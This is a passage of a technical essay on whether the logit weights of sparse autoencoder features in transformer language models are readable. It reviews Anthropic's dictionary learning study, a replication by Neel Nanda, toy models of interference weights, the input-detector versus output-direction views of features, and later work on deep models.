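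The number of intervals also overstates the sample size for judging logit weights. A feature has the same logit weights at every activation, so the 412 scores involve at most 162 lists of promoted tokens, some of which belong to neurons.

Jermyn could also see the promoted tokens when he formed his interpretation, which made it easier to find one that fit them. The tokens could even have raised the score for the texts, if they suggested a theme he wouldn't otherwise have seen there. So Jermyn tested whether a single interpretation can cover both the texts and the promoted tokens.

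A neuron may score 0 even if the tokens it promotes form a clear group, because the texts on which it fires may be too jumbled to give the rater an interpretation to compare those tokens with. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 that promote such groups, for instance years. The low scores therefore don't establish that the neurons' logit weights are unreadable. The gap between features and neurons may also be narrower in some other comparisons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that it is small for the units of the model's own MLP layers.

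### The automated test

The automated test measured logit weights directly. Anthropic's language model Claude 2 first wrote a short explanation of each feature. In a separate conversation, it used the explanation to judge whether each of 100 tokens would plausibly come next after the feature fired. Half of the tokens had high logit weights and half were random, so guessing would get 50% right. Claude averaged 74% correct for features and 58% for neurons.

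Bricken and colleagues correctly describe the tokens in this test as previously unseen. According to the last appendix, Claude had 49 samples of text and the feature's top and bottom tokens when it wrote the explanations. The researchers therefore left the ten highest tokens out of the test and used roughly the next fifty.

Claude wrote the explanation after seeing a feature's top-ranked tokens, then judged the tokens ranked just below them, which it had not seen. If the top ten tokens are all pieces of Arabic characters, an explanation that mentions Arabic will make the next fifty easy to recognise, whether or not Claude could have inferred them from the texts. The test is therefore closer to measuring whether the list is coherent, with the lower tokens fitting both the top ones and the texts.

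As a safeguard, the researchers asked Claude to keep its explanations short and not to list specific tokens on which the feature fires. For 13% of the features, Claude failed to mark its answer properly, so the test used its entire chain of reasoning, which could reveal more. But this happened more often for neurons (19%), and the long explanations didn't lead to significantly different scores.

The comparison with neurons is still valid, because Claude also saw the top ten tokens for them. The median of 50% for a version of the model with shuffled weights confirms that seeing these tokens didn't help when the rest of the list had no pattern. But the absolute figure of 74% is doubtful, because it would probably have been lower without the extra information.

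The test may have been too strict in other respects. One feature in a larger dictionary predicts the "19" in "COVID-19". Its logit weights could make sense with only one high value, but the test would skip that token and use the next fifty, which may be unrelated to the feature. If a feature promotes a very large group of tokens, such as all nouns, many of the random tokens will be plausible too, and Claude will be marked wrong for accepting them. Nobody has worked out whether these errors outweigh Claude's advantage from seeing the top tokens.

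### How many features is "mostly"?

An average score of 74% doesn't show how many features had logit weights that made sense. Claude could have scored 100% on the 48% of features with readable logit weights and 50% on the rest, whose weights were unreadable. It could also have scored 74% on every feature, perhaps because it correctly rejected all 50 random tokens but recognised only 24 of the 50 promoted ones.

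The last appendix gives a median score of 74% for features, the same as the average. This rules out the split between perfect and hopeless features, which would have a median of 50%. At least half of the features scored 74% or more, which someone guessing on 100 tokens would do only about once in a million attempts. The median for neurons was 53%, below their average of 58%, which suggests that a minority of neurons with readable weights pulled the average up.

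So the evidence supports saying that more than a few features have sensible logit weights. Whether "mostly" is right depends on what score counts as sensible, and Bricken and colleagues don't specify one. If the features' scores were spread evenly between 50% and 98%, which would match the reported average and median, 79% of the features would pass with a pass mark of 60%, but only 38% with a pass mark of 80%. Both pass marks seem defensible to me in ordinary language, but most features would pass only with the lower one.

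*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) concludes that a high average on automated tests doesn't by itself show that an autoencoder has recovered features the model computes with.

Readable features would also not explain the whole MLP layer. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the neuron activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. The features' logit weights give no information about the remaining 21%. The researchers consider such percentages overestimates because the baseline, a model with no MLP activity, is especially poor.

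### A replication on another one-layer model

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, repeated the work on a different one-layer model and published the results as *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023). His model had 2,048 neurons, and its training text was 80% web pages and 20% Python code. He trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on 2 billion tokens, a quarter as many as Anthropic used.

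Nanda reports that the core results held up and that a significant fraction of the features were interpretable. Of the first eight he looked at, leaving out very rare ones, six seemed interpretable. He says he didn't study this rigorously. Eight features are also too few for a precise estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 97%.

He describes the promoted tokens for two of the six. One feature fires on headlines and other text in title case, and promotes tokens that begin with a capital letter or come in the middle of a word. The other fires on phrases such as "and I" and promotes "'ll", as in "and I'll". Both sets of tokens make sense, but his count of six in eight covers interpretability in general, so it doesn't separately measure how often logit weights are readable.

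The very rare features matter much more here than in Anthropic's dictionary. About 60% of Nanda's features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and those he examined were not interpretable. If none of the rare features are interpretable, six in eight of the rest is only 30% of the whole dictionary. He suspects that the difference from Anthropic's results may come from his simpler method of resetting features that had stopped firing. The rare features contributed little to the reconstruction, so there is a good case for leaving them out, but anyone making a claim about "most features" needs to specify which ones they are counting.

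These rare features also had nearly the same encoder direction, and a second autoencoder with a different random start learned that direction too. Nanda tried several ways to interpret it, including looking at its effect on the output. It didn't promote any small group of tokens, though its weights were related to whether a token begins with a space. Different autoencoders can therefore learn the same direction even when its top tokens don't form an interpretable group.

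The models' dimensions make readable logit weights more impressive than they might seem. Nanda also points out that his model's residual stream has 512 dimensions, a quarter of the number of neurons, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in which the neuron activations can vary have no effect on the output. Anthropic's model has the same proportions, with 512 neurons and 128 dimensions. An autoencoder trained on neuron activations has to reconstruct even the activity that the output weights discard, so it could have filled its dictionary with directions whose small remaining effect on the logits had no pattern. In Anthropic's model, at least half of the features that the researchers tested did have a pattern in their effect on the logits.

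## Why does most of a feature's logit vector look like noise?

The residual stream is narrow, which makes readable logit weights surprising and also explains the large central hump in the histograms. A feature for Arabic script only needs to raise the scores of perhaps a few hundred Arabic tokens. But it has a nonzero weight on almost every token in the vocabulary, and most of these weights follow no visible pattern.

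### Too many tokens for the space

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about as many as GPT-2, and a residual stream of 128 dimensions, like Anthropic's one-layer model. A feature adds a vector of 128 numbers to the residual stream, and those numbers determine all 50,000 of its logit weights. Training could find a vector that gives as many as 128 tokens exactly the right weights, but those would determine the weights of the other 49,872.

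A random direction shows roughly how large these leftover weights are. If the direction and all the token vectors have length 1, each logit weight is the cosine of the angle between the direction and a token's vector. The squares of the direction's 128 coordinates add up to 1, so the square of a typical weight is about 1/128, and the weights spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√128, or about 0.09. If they follow a normal distribution, the largest of the 50,000 will be about 4.2 standard deviations above zero (0.37), and the tenth largest about 3.5 (0.31).

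The hump is almost as wide for a learned feature as for a random direction. If the token vectors cover the space evenly, the squares of the 50,000 weights add up to 50,000/128, or about 391, for any direction. Suppose a feature gives each of 300 Arabic tokens a weight of 0.5, more than five times the typical random weight. Their squares add up to 75, which leaves 316 for the other 49,700 tokens, so the typical weight among those is still 0.08. Real token vectors differ in length and cluster together, so these figures are only a guide.

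Bricken and colleagues attribute most of the hump to interference weights, which are one of four things they would expect to see under superposition. But the calculation suggests that the hump alone is weak evidence that the MLP layer stores more properties than it has neurons. Any ordinary language model has more tokens than residual dimensions, so the hump would appear even if every neuron responded to exactly one property.

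### Themes that arise by chance

Even a random direction has a list of top ten tokens, and the list may look themed because related tokens tend to have similar vectors. If "Monday" is near the top, "Tuesday" is probably close behind. A claim that logit weights are readable therefore needs a baseline of blind scores for the lists that random directions produce when multiplied by the same trained unembedding.

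Geva and colleagues compared the vectors that neurons add to the residual stream with random vectors, and their breakdown shows which themes arise by chance. In GPT-2, patterns based on meaning covered 24.9% of the top tokens for real vectors but only 4% for random ones. Patterns of all kinds covered 37% and 16%, so the remaining patterns, mostly grammatical, covered about 12% in both cases. In the model trained on Wikipedia, all the patterns in the random lists were groups of names, which make up a large part of that model's vocabulary. The baseline used only ten random vectors, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that a list of mammals is better evidence of a real pattern than a list of surnames or past-tense verbs.

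The shuffled model in Anthropic's automated test is a weaker baseline than random directions in the trained model. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of every weight matrix, so related tokens no longer had similar vectors. In the trained model, a random direction can favor related tokens by chance, and Claude's median score of 50% on the shuffled model doesn't show how well it would have done on such directions. The neurons' logit weights were computed with the trained unembedding, but neurons aren't random directions either.

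Other studies have compared autoencoders with random baselines, but on different measures. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an autoencoder with 131,072 random directions, each used for both encoding and decoding. Only the 50 most active could fire at once. The paper tested whether changing a feature's activation had an explainable effect on the model's output. Trained features had more explainable effects in later layers, while random features had uninterpretable effects even there. This is encouraging for logit weights, since a feature's direct effect should matter most near the output.

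*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) reports an apparently opposite result. Autoencoders with random feature directions or random activation patterns scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. But these baselines fixed only some parts of the autoencoder at random values. A feature could therefore fire in recognisable contexts even though its decoder direction, which determines the tokens it promotes, was random. So good scores for the contexts in which features fire can't replace a baseline for the logit weights themselves.

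### The same feature in two models

Another way to separate pattern from noise is to train a second model and see which weights recur. Bricken and colleagues trained another one-layer transformer on the same text with the same settings but a different random start, and trained an autoencoder on its activations. They matched each feature in the first model with the feature in the second whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over about 41 million tokens.

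The two models' Arabic features have an activation correlation of 0.91, but their logit weights have a correlation of only 0.23. The reason is visible in a scatter plot with one model's weights on each axis. The Arabic tokens cluster in the top right corner, with high weights in both models. Nearly all the other tokens form a round cloud in the middle, where a token's weight in one model barely predicts its weight in the other.

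A correlation over the whole vocabulary counts every token equally, so the many tokens with weights near zero dominate it. As an invented example, suppose two features have the same weights on 300 tokens, each seven times the standard deviation of the remaining weights, and unrelated weights on the other 49,700. Their correlation will be about 0.23, so a correlation this low is compatible with complete agreement on the tokens with large weights.

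The most extreme case is a feature that fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations such as "@pone.0082392", and sometimes on the abbreviations of two other PLOS journals. The activations of its versions in the two models have a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights are negatively correlated. The full stop, which follows "pone" in these citations, is the only token with a high weight in both models. Every other token lies within the hump.

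A negative correlation can arise here by chance. If the full stop's weight were ten times the standard deviation of the hump in both models and all the other weights were unrelated, the expected correlation would be only 0.002, so slight chance disagreement among the other tokens could make it negative. Bricken and colleagues found similar gaps between activation and logit-weight correlations across many features.

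### Counting only the tokens that follow

To compare what features do to predictions, Bricken and colleagues needed a measure that ignores tokens the model was never going to produce. They considered ablating each feature at every position in a large sample of text and comparing the changes in the model's predictions, but this would have taken too much computing power. They used an approximation instead:

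attribution at a position = feature's activation there × logit weight of the token that actually comes next

A feature's attribution vector lists this value at many randomly chosen positions. The attribution similarity of two features is the correlation between their attribution vectors.

Suppose the "pone" feature has an activation of 5 on "pone" and a logit weight of 2 for the full stop. Its attribution at that position is 5 × 2 = 10. The attribution is zero wherever the feature is inactive, and the weights of tokens that never follow "pone" don't enter the calculation. The feature in the second model also has large positive attributions in these citations, so the two features look alike by this measure. Across the dictionary, features with similar activations usually had similar attributions, so they helped to predict the same tokens.

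Part of this agreement comes from the activations, because two features that are inactive in the same places share many zeros. The logit weights still matter, because the attributions would have opposite signs if the full stop had a positive weight in one model and a negative weight in the other.

A more serious limitation is that attribution similarity is based only on the token that came next. A feature can also improve a prediction by lowering the score of a plausible wrong token, and the measure doesn't count that. Some weights in the hump could therefore still be useful.

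### Interference or unrecognised work?

Bricken and colleagues suggest that most of the weights in the hump would ideally be exactly zero, but that overlap between features prevents this. Training can leave these weights nonzero because they do little harm when the rest of the model has already made a token very unlikely.

Some of these small weights may instead be useful in ways nobody has understood yet. The comparison between models doesn't exclude this. One model might lower a wrong token's score through small contributions from twenty features, while the other uses a different twenty. The weights would then differ between the models even though all of them were useful. Deciding between the explanations requires removing weights and checking whether the predictions get worse.

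Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, did this in a network simple enough for the right answer to be known in advance. The network receives 100 numbers, each of which is nonzero only 2% of the time. It compresses them into 20 dimensions with a matrix W and then tries to reproduce them:

output = ReLU(WᵀW · input + **b**)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and **b** is a bias. The product WᵀW contains 10,000 effective weights, one for each pair of input and output. With enough dimensions, the ideal solution would connect each output only to its own input, using 100 weights and setting the other 9,900 to zero. That solution is impossible in 20 dimensions, so training leaves some of the unwanted weights nonzero.

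The researchers then removed each weight in turn and measured how much the network's error changed. A histogram of the weights resembled the Hebrew feature's, with harmful or useless weights in a hump around zero and useful ones to the right. The researchers also trained a second network from a different random start. All the useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other, much as in the scatter plot for Arabic.

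This shows that superposition can produce such plots, but not that it produced them in the language model. Olah and colleagues chose the setup to match the earlier plots and stopped training early because that improved the match. With longer training, the interference weights became more regular, though they still differed between the networks. They present the note as preliminary and ask readers to place little confidence in its claims.

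They also built a harder version, with 128 inputs in 16 dimensions, in which the ideal output depends on a random mixture of inputs. The useful weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, as they seem to for the base64 feature, so no size cut-off could separate them. The overlap was difficult to produce, and the researchers couldn't find settings that preserved it when they trained the network to convergence.

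### A test in a trained language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) moved the test to a real one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. The model has no layer norm, so the logit weights are exact. Instead of a sparse autoencoder, they used a transcoder, a similar network that learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. They calculated all 331 million direct connections among the model's tokens, positions, features and logits.

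They scored these connections in two ways. Helpfulness is the average amount by which the model's loss rises when one removes the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the output probabilities, for better or worse. For a feature's logit weight it is

½ × weight² × average of [activation² × *p*(1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the probability that the model gives the token. The last factor shows why a large weight may hardly matter. For a token with a probability of one in a million, the weight would have to be about 400 times as large as for a token with a probability of 20% to be equally effective.

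In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, and another 12.7% never had any effect. Pure noise would give a similar result, so this doesn't show that many small weights are useful. If a token never follows when a feature is active, any negative weight on it helps slightly, by lowering a probability that ought to be zero, and any positive weight hurts. Random weights would be negative about half the time, so about half of them would help on such tokens.

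The amount of help is more informative than the number of helpful weights. Turner and colleagues estimate that the most helpful 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total help, and the most helpful 13.6% provide 99%. They also removed many weights at once, which tests whether weights that seem useless individually are useful together. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats (the unit for loss measured with natural logarithms), while the whole model improves on uniform guessing by 4.94 nats.

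These results support the interference explanation for most weights, but they don't show that every small weight is noise. Removing the smallest weights did much more damage than removing the same number of the least effective ones, so some small weights must matter. The exception was the features' negative logit weights, where ranking by effectiveness had no such advantage. The features' logit weights make up only about 5% of all the connections, so the overall pruning figures mostly describe other parts of the model.

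Large weights can be interference too. The largest weight on the direct path from the token "IN" to the logits is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. This path involves no learned features, so a badly trained dictionary can't be the cause.

The same problem can affect a feature's largest weights. Turner and colleagues describe a feature for Chinese text whose largest weights are on a Chinese full stop and on the first parts of Chinese characters, and these weights help. Another feature fires mainly at the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights are on tokens in Arabic script. A judge who saw only the list would probably call it readable because the tokens form an obvious group, yet the weights are ineffective and harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves the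 Arabic tokens down, though some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones near the top.

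## Is a feature a detector of inputs or a direction in the model's output?

The feature that fires on French word endings but promotes Arabic tokens is unusual. For most of the features described so far, the logit weights fit the contexts in which the feature fires. How surprising this is depends on whether a feature is fundamentally a detector of some kind of text or a direction in the model's output. If it is a detector, it is a real discovery that its effects on the output suit the text it detects. Sensible logit weights are much less surprising if it is an output direction.

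### Two descriptions of the base64 feature

Described as a detector of inputs, the main base64 feature detects base64 text, and it raises the logits of tokens such as "zf" and "mF" because they are likely to come next in such text. Described as a direction in the model's output, the feature is a change to the logits that favours those tokens, and base64 text is simply where that change mostly helps prediction.

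Bricken and colleagues write that every feature in their one-layer model is an "input feature" and can also be interpreted as an "action feature". Their example is the feature for "the" in mathematical prose, which also fires on "special" and "this". The feature's effect on the output explains these extra words better than describing it as a detector of "the" does, because all three words can come before a mathematical noun and the feature promotes such nouns. They still mostly present features by their inputs, naming them after the text they fire on and matching them across models by their activations.

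Base64 text is usually followed by more base64 text, so the base64 feature promotes tokens on which it would itself fire and doesn't help us choose between the two descriptions. In variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, one feature fires on the capitalised words and another on the underscores, and each promotes tokens that activate the other. We could call the second an "underscore feature" if we describe it by its inputs, or a "capitals feature" if we describe it by the tokens it promotes.

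### The argument for the output description

In October 2023, soon after the paper came out, nostalgebraist (who had introduced the logit lens) argued that the output description is closer to how the autoencoder works. The argument starts from the fact that an MLP layer affects the rest of a model only through what it adds to the residual stream.

In a one-layer model, the layer's output is effectively an update to the logits. If we treat the scale as fixed, this update is a linear function of the neuron activations. The text affects the activations much less directly, through attention and several non-linear steps.

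The consequence for the autoencoder is easiest to see in symbols. Let M be the product of the output weights, the approximate layer norm and the unembedding. The autoencoder approximates the activations **x** as a sum of decoder directions, and multiplying both sides by M gives

**x**M ≈ **b**M + *f*₁(**x**) **d**₁M + *f*₂(**x**) **d**₂M + …

The left side is the logit update, apart from a constant, and each **d**M is a feature's logit weights before centering. An autoencoder that splits the activations into a few parts therefore splits the logit update into the same few parts. On this view, a feature is a direction that is absent from most logit updates but strongly present in certain rare contexts.

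Looking at the words a feature promotes makes some odd detectors easier to understand. According to Claude's explanation, one feature in the main dictionary fires on "the", especially in materials science writing. The feature promotes "magnetic", "coupling", "electron" and "scattering". A model needs some way to predict those words, whereas it is hard to see why one with 512 neurons would track "the" in materials science for its own sake. The training text includes many scientific papers, where those words often follow "the", so the feature's strongest activations are mostly on "the" in such papers.

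If that is right, the feature should also fire after other words that can introduce the same nouns. nostalgebraist noticed that it sometimes fires on "each" and "with" in similar contexts. This is encouraging, but it comes from a quick look at examples. A proper test would measure how often the feature fires wherever its promoted tokens are likely.

The output description also suggests why a feature's activation seems to track confidence. When there is stronger evidence that the text is base64, the model should move the logits further towards base64 tokens, and a feature with a fixed direction can only do this by activating more strongly. Bricken and colleagues use similar reasoning to justify the formulas they compared their features with. They expect training to make activations follow the log-likelihood of a context, because features act linearly on the logits.

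Bricken and colleagues treat downstream effects as a check on the features because the autoencoder never receives those effects in training. It does receive activations that are one fixed matrix away from the logit updates, however, so finding that the logit weights make sense is a less independent check than it first appears.

But the linear relation can't produce readable logit weights by itself. It holds just as well in the version of the model with shuffled weights, where Claude recognised promoted tokens no better than chance. Readable logit weights also require logit updates built from sensible adjustments, which the model has to learn. So readable weights are still evidence about the model, even if they are weaker evidence that the autoencoder has divided the model's activity correctly.

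### Errors in activations and errors in logits

The argument would be airtight if an autoencoder trained on activations were the same as one trained on logit updates. nostalgebraist points out that it isn't, because the training minimises squared error in the activations. If the reconstruction misses by a vector **e**, the two squared errors are

- in the activations: **e** · **e**
- in the logit update: **e**M · **e**M

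These are proportional for every possible **e** only if M stretches all directions equally. M can't do this in Anthropic's model, because the output weights discard at least three quarters of the dimensions of neuron activity. The autoencoder's training loss still counts errors in those dimensions as much as errors in the others.

In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Nanda reports that a significant fraction of each encoder and decoder vector lies in the dimensions that the output weights discard. For a random direction in his model, the fraction would be 75%, give or take about one percentage point. It varied much more across learned features, so the discarded dimensions matter more for some features than for others.

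Both nostalgebraist and Nanda still guess that the difference is small in practice. nostalgebraist thinks so because training should make the neurons roughly equally important to the logits. Nanda doubts that the output weights change the features much, and recommends training on the layer's output instead, which would also make the autoencoder a quarter of the size. Neither compared the two kinds of training on the same model.

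The closest test is in a deeper model. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained ordinary autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, along with a second kind trained on the model's output. For the second kind, they put the autoencoder's reconstruction back into the model and penalised any change in the final next-token probabilities, whether or not the reconstruction resembled the original activations. They then compared autoencoders that raised the model's loss by similar amounts:

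| Layer | Active features per token, trained on activations | Active features per token, trained on output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.5 | 33.4 |
| 6 | 69.4 | 27.5 |
| 10 | 162.7 | 62.3 |

The ordinary autoencoders needed more than twice as many active features, so much of what they reconstruct must matter little to the output. Of the three layers tested, layer 10 had the widest gap, even though only two of the model's twelve layers come after it. This counts against non-linear transformations in the later layers as the cause, because the gap should then shrink towards the end of the model.

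This is evidence against treating the two kinds of training as interchangeable, but it doesn't settle the one-layer case, where activations and logits are related much more simply. The directions also differed, and at layer 6 many features trained on the output had no close match among the ordinary ones. The features trained on the output also changed a lot when Braun and colleagues repeated the training from a different random start, while the ordinary features stayed similar. In a deep model, then, many different dictionaries can preserve the output about equally well, so the output alone doesn't determine the features.

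### The encoder does a different job

The output description also explains little about the encoder. If a feature were only an output direction, the obvious way to measure how much of it is present would be to take the dot product of the activations with the decoder direction. The encoder and decoder directions would then be the same, and Cunningham and colleagues forced them to be equal in their autoencoders.

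Detecting a feature with its decoder direction works badly when features overlap. Suppose feature A has the decoder direction (1, 0) and feature B has (0.8, 0.6). When only B is present, with strength 1, the activations are (0.8, 0.6). Their dot product with A's decoder direction is 0.8, so A appears strongly active when it is absent. The encoder direction (1, −1.33) avoids this because it gives 1 for A and 0 for B. Its cosine similarity with A's decoder direction is only 0.6, where 1 would mean they point the same way.

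Nanda calls the two vectors the detection direction and the representation direction. In his replication, which let them differ, their median cosine similarity was 0.5, excluding the very rare features. Two random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions would usually have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so the vectors are clearly related but far from identical. Bricken and colleagues found the same pattern in their three base64 features, whose decoder directions are close together while their encoder directions are further apart. They think this prevents the features from being mistaken for one another.

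The output description therefore has to include the other active features, because a feature fires when its direction is needed *in addition to* theirs. In the example, the activations have a large component along A's decoder direction, but A is correctly inactive because B accounts for that component. The encoder has to compute from the neurons' activity whether a feature is needed. It can use any difference in that activity between two contexts, including differences that the output weights discard.

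The opposite view starts from the encoder. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels. A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a property from a model's activations. On this view, the encoder detects and the decoder generates, which seems to me a fair way to divide their roles.

*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) builds a dictionary of pure output directions. It learns its features from the rows of the unembedding, without using any activations, and then splits a token's score into contributions from these features, an offset and a remainder. Readable tokens are unsurprising here, since the features are learned only from token vectors. A sparse autoencoder's features instead depend on which activations occur together in real text, so their logit weights might not have been readable.

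### What feature splitting looks like from the output

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same model, several narrower features often replace one broad one, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. One of their larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that fire mainly on "the". Having so many seems more reasonable when we look at their logit weights than when we treat them only as detectors, because the versions for machine learning, algebra and physics promote different nouns. Larger dictionaries also have separate features for "the" and "a", which come before slightly different sets of noun phrases.

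Bricken and colleagues use the model's output to explain why it would have a feature for "the" in physics papers, rather than just adding the effects of a feature for "the" and a feature for physics. Adding logits multiplies odds, so if the "the" feature triples the odds of "Lagrangian" and the physics feature multiplies them by 20, together they multiply the odds by 60. If the right factor for "the" in a physics paper is 200, the model can't reach it by strengthening either feature without making "Lagrangian" too likely somewhere else. A separate feature for the combination lets it make this sharper prediction.

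Bricken and colleagues also consider that the combined features may be an artifact of the autoencoder's sparsity penalty. Suppose the model represents "the" and physics separately, as perpendicular directions that are each present with strength 1. Two features would incur a penalty of 2. One combined feature pointing halfway between them needs an activation of only √2 (about 1.4) to give the same result, so the penalty favours it. But they believe that the model's need for sharp predictions is at least part of the explanation.

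Readable logit weights aren't enough to decide between these explanations because the top tokens of a mixture can also make sense, as with the Einstein feature. One would have to show that the combination promotes some tokens by more than the sum of the two separate effects.

The base64 features are a clearer example. The 512-feature dictionary has one, and the 4,096-feature dictionary has three. One of the three fires mostly on letters. Another fires mostly on digits and predicts nearly the same tokens as the letter feature, except that it doesn't predict more digits.

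This difference comes from how the tokenizer splits text. If the characters 8 and 9 appear next to each other, the tokenizer makes them a single token, "89", so a token that is just "8" can't come before another digit, even in a random base64 string. The logit weights show that the two features' distinction between kinds of character is useful for prediction, though it seems arbitrary when the features are viewed only as detectors.

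The third base64 feature was harder to explain, but its inputs provided an explanation. It responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. Bricken and colleagues then decoded the texts on which it fired most strongly and found that they contained ordinary ASCII text, unlike those of the other two features. All three features promote plausible base64 tokens, so a list of top tokens would have given little hint of this difference.

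The distinction could still help with prediction. Every ASCII character's code starts with a zero bit, so when ASCII text is encoded in base64, the first character in each group of four must be a capital letter or one of "a" to "f". The paper doesn't address whether the third feature's logit weights reflect this.

Splitting also explains why some features in a small dictionary seem pointless. Some fire on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. The model doesn't need MLP neurons for this, since it can learn which tokens usually follow "P" without them. In larger dictionaries, the "P" feature splits into many features that fire in different contexts and have different effects on the logits, which the single feature had averaged together.

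Braun and colleagues found that decoder directions were more tightly clustered in their ordinary dictionaries than in the dictionaries trained on the model's output. They take this as a sign of more feature splitting in the ordinary dictionaries. If they are right, some fine distinctions between features help to reconstruct activations but do little to improve the model's predictions.

### Where the two descriptions come apart

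The whole argument for the output description depends on the MLP layer being the last one. In a deep model, later layers can use a feature in ways unrelated to its direct effect on the logits. Liu and Deng note that a feature may, for example, change how much later positions attend to the position where it fires.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) turned the distinction into two scores for features from Google's Gemma-2 models. Both scores use the 20 tokens with the feature's highest logit weights. To compute the input score, they take the tokens that activate the feature most strongly and find the fraction that are on this list. To compute the output score, they force the feature to a high activation while the model processes "In my experience," and measure how much more likely a token from the list becomes.

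A feature from layer 8 of the smaller model has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of nearly zero. Its top tokens are versions of "primary", and it fires on that word. When Arad and colleagues set its activation very high, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. A feature from layer 22, whose top tokens include "hair", has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Few features scored high on both.

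The names of the scores are a little misleading. A low input score means only that a feature doesn't promote the tokens on which it fires. The materials science feature would have an input score near zero, because it fires on "the" and promotes "magnetic", but it still responds to a specific kind of input. A full description of a feature covers both when it fires and what it then does, so *From Input to Output* (2026) defines a feature's interpretation as a mapping from the first to the second.

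nostalgebraist was unsure how much the output description mattered in practice, and noted that other teams had found similar features in deeper models. But he predicted that the idea of features as logit directions would have to break down somewhere in deep networks, because inner MLP layers don't act on the logits only through the direct path. He wondered whether an autoencoder could be made to separate features that work through the direct path, with readable logit weights, from features that work through later layers and have unreadable ones, though he wasn't sure that this would even be desirable.

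## In deep models, which features have readable logit weights?

In the one-layer model, a feature's logit weights describe nearly everything it does to the output, but most features in a deep model can also affect the output through the many layers above them. How often their logit weights are readable depends heavily on the layer. In the early layers, it also seems to depend on whether the model uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens.

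### What later layers do to a feature

Suppose a feature sits at layer 10 of a model with 40 layers. Later layers only add to the residual stream, so the feature's contribution remains a term in the final sum, and its logit weights correctly describe what that term does to the logits. But the 30 later layers also take the stream as input, and any of them may cancel the contribution or use it to compute something else. *PatchLens* (2026) makes this point about the logit lens, noting that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10, and that information the model relies on later may never appear as a top token.

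The feature may also be stored in a format that the unembedding can't decode, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a critical limitation of the logit lens.

Some features may have no matching tokens. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which they chose because they expected to find abstract features there. They found some, including one for security vulnerabilities in code. In the one-layer study, researchers could check the Arabic feature against the set of Arabic tokens, but Templeton and colleagues report that this technique "does not generalize to more abstract features". Insecure code has no vocabulary of its own, so a feature could detect it perfectly and still have top tokens with no obvious theme.

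### Two projections and three tests

Liu and Deng counted readable features at every layer of three models: Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They used existing autoencoders and calculated two scores for each feature and token:

input scores = encoder direction · W_E

output scores = FinalNorm(decoder direction) · W_U

W_E contains the model's token embeddings, arranged so that the product gives one number per token. A high input score means that the token's embedding tends to activate the feature. The output scores are the feature's logit weights, except that FinalNorm, the model's last rescaling step, acts on the decoder direction alone. It rescales each direction to the length of a whole residual vector, as if the feature were the only thing in the residual stream.

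Liu and Deng considered 23 statistics for deciding whether a list of scores is readable and kept three that were only moderately correlated with each other. A feature has to pass a test on all three to count as readable.

- **Similar spelling.** For each pair among the ten highest-scoring tokens, count the single-character edits that turn one into the other, divide by the length of the longer token, and subtract the result from 1. The score is the average over all pairs.
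- **Similar embeddings.** This is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of the same ten tokens.
- **Concentrated scores.** Apply the softmax to the 100 highest scores and calculate the entropy. It is 0 if one token takes everything and about 4.6 if all 100 are equal.

The cut-offs for the logit weights differ between the models:

| Model | Layer that set the cut-offs | Spelling, at least | Embeddings, at least | Entropy, at most |
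|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 16 | 0.157 | 0.292 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27 | 0.195 | 0.332 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 0.154 | 0.092 | 2.91 |

A feature at layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B passes easily. Its top tokens include "trusted", "Trust", "distrust" and "mistrust", and it scores 0.47 for spelling, 0.52 for embeddings and 0.09 for entropy.

The spelling test favours variants of a single word. The words "red", "blue", "green" and "yellow" have an average spelling similarity of 0.156, so a list of only these words would fail in both Gemma models, though anyone would call it readable. Real lists of ten tokens often include the same word with and without a capital letter, which raises the score, and the list with "freezer", "ice" and "chilled" did pass. But a feature whose top tokens are ten different words on one topic is less likely to pass. Groups that share only letters can also pass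 the tests, as "Ex", "exh" and "exc" did.

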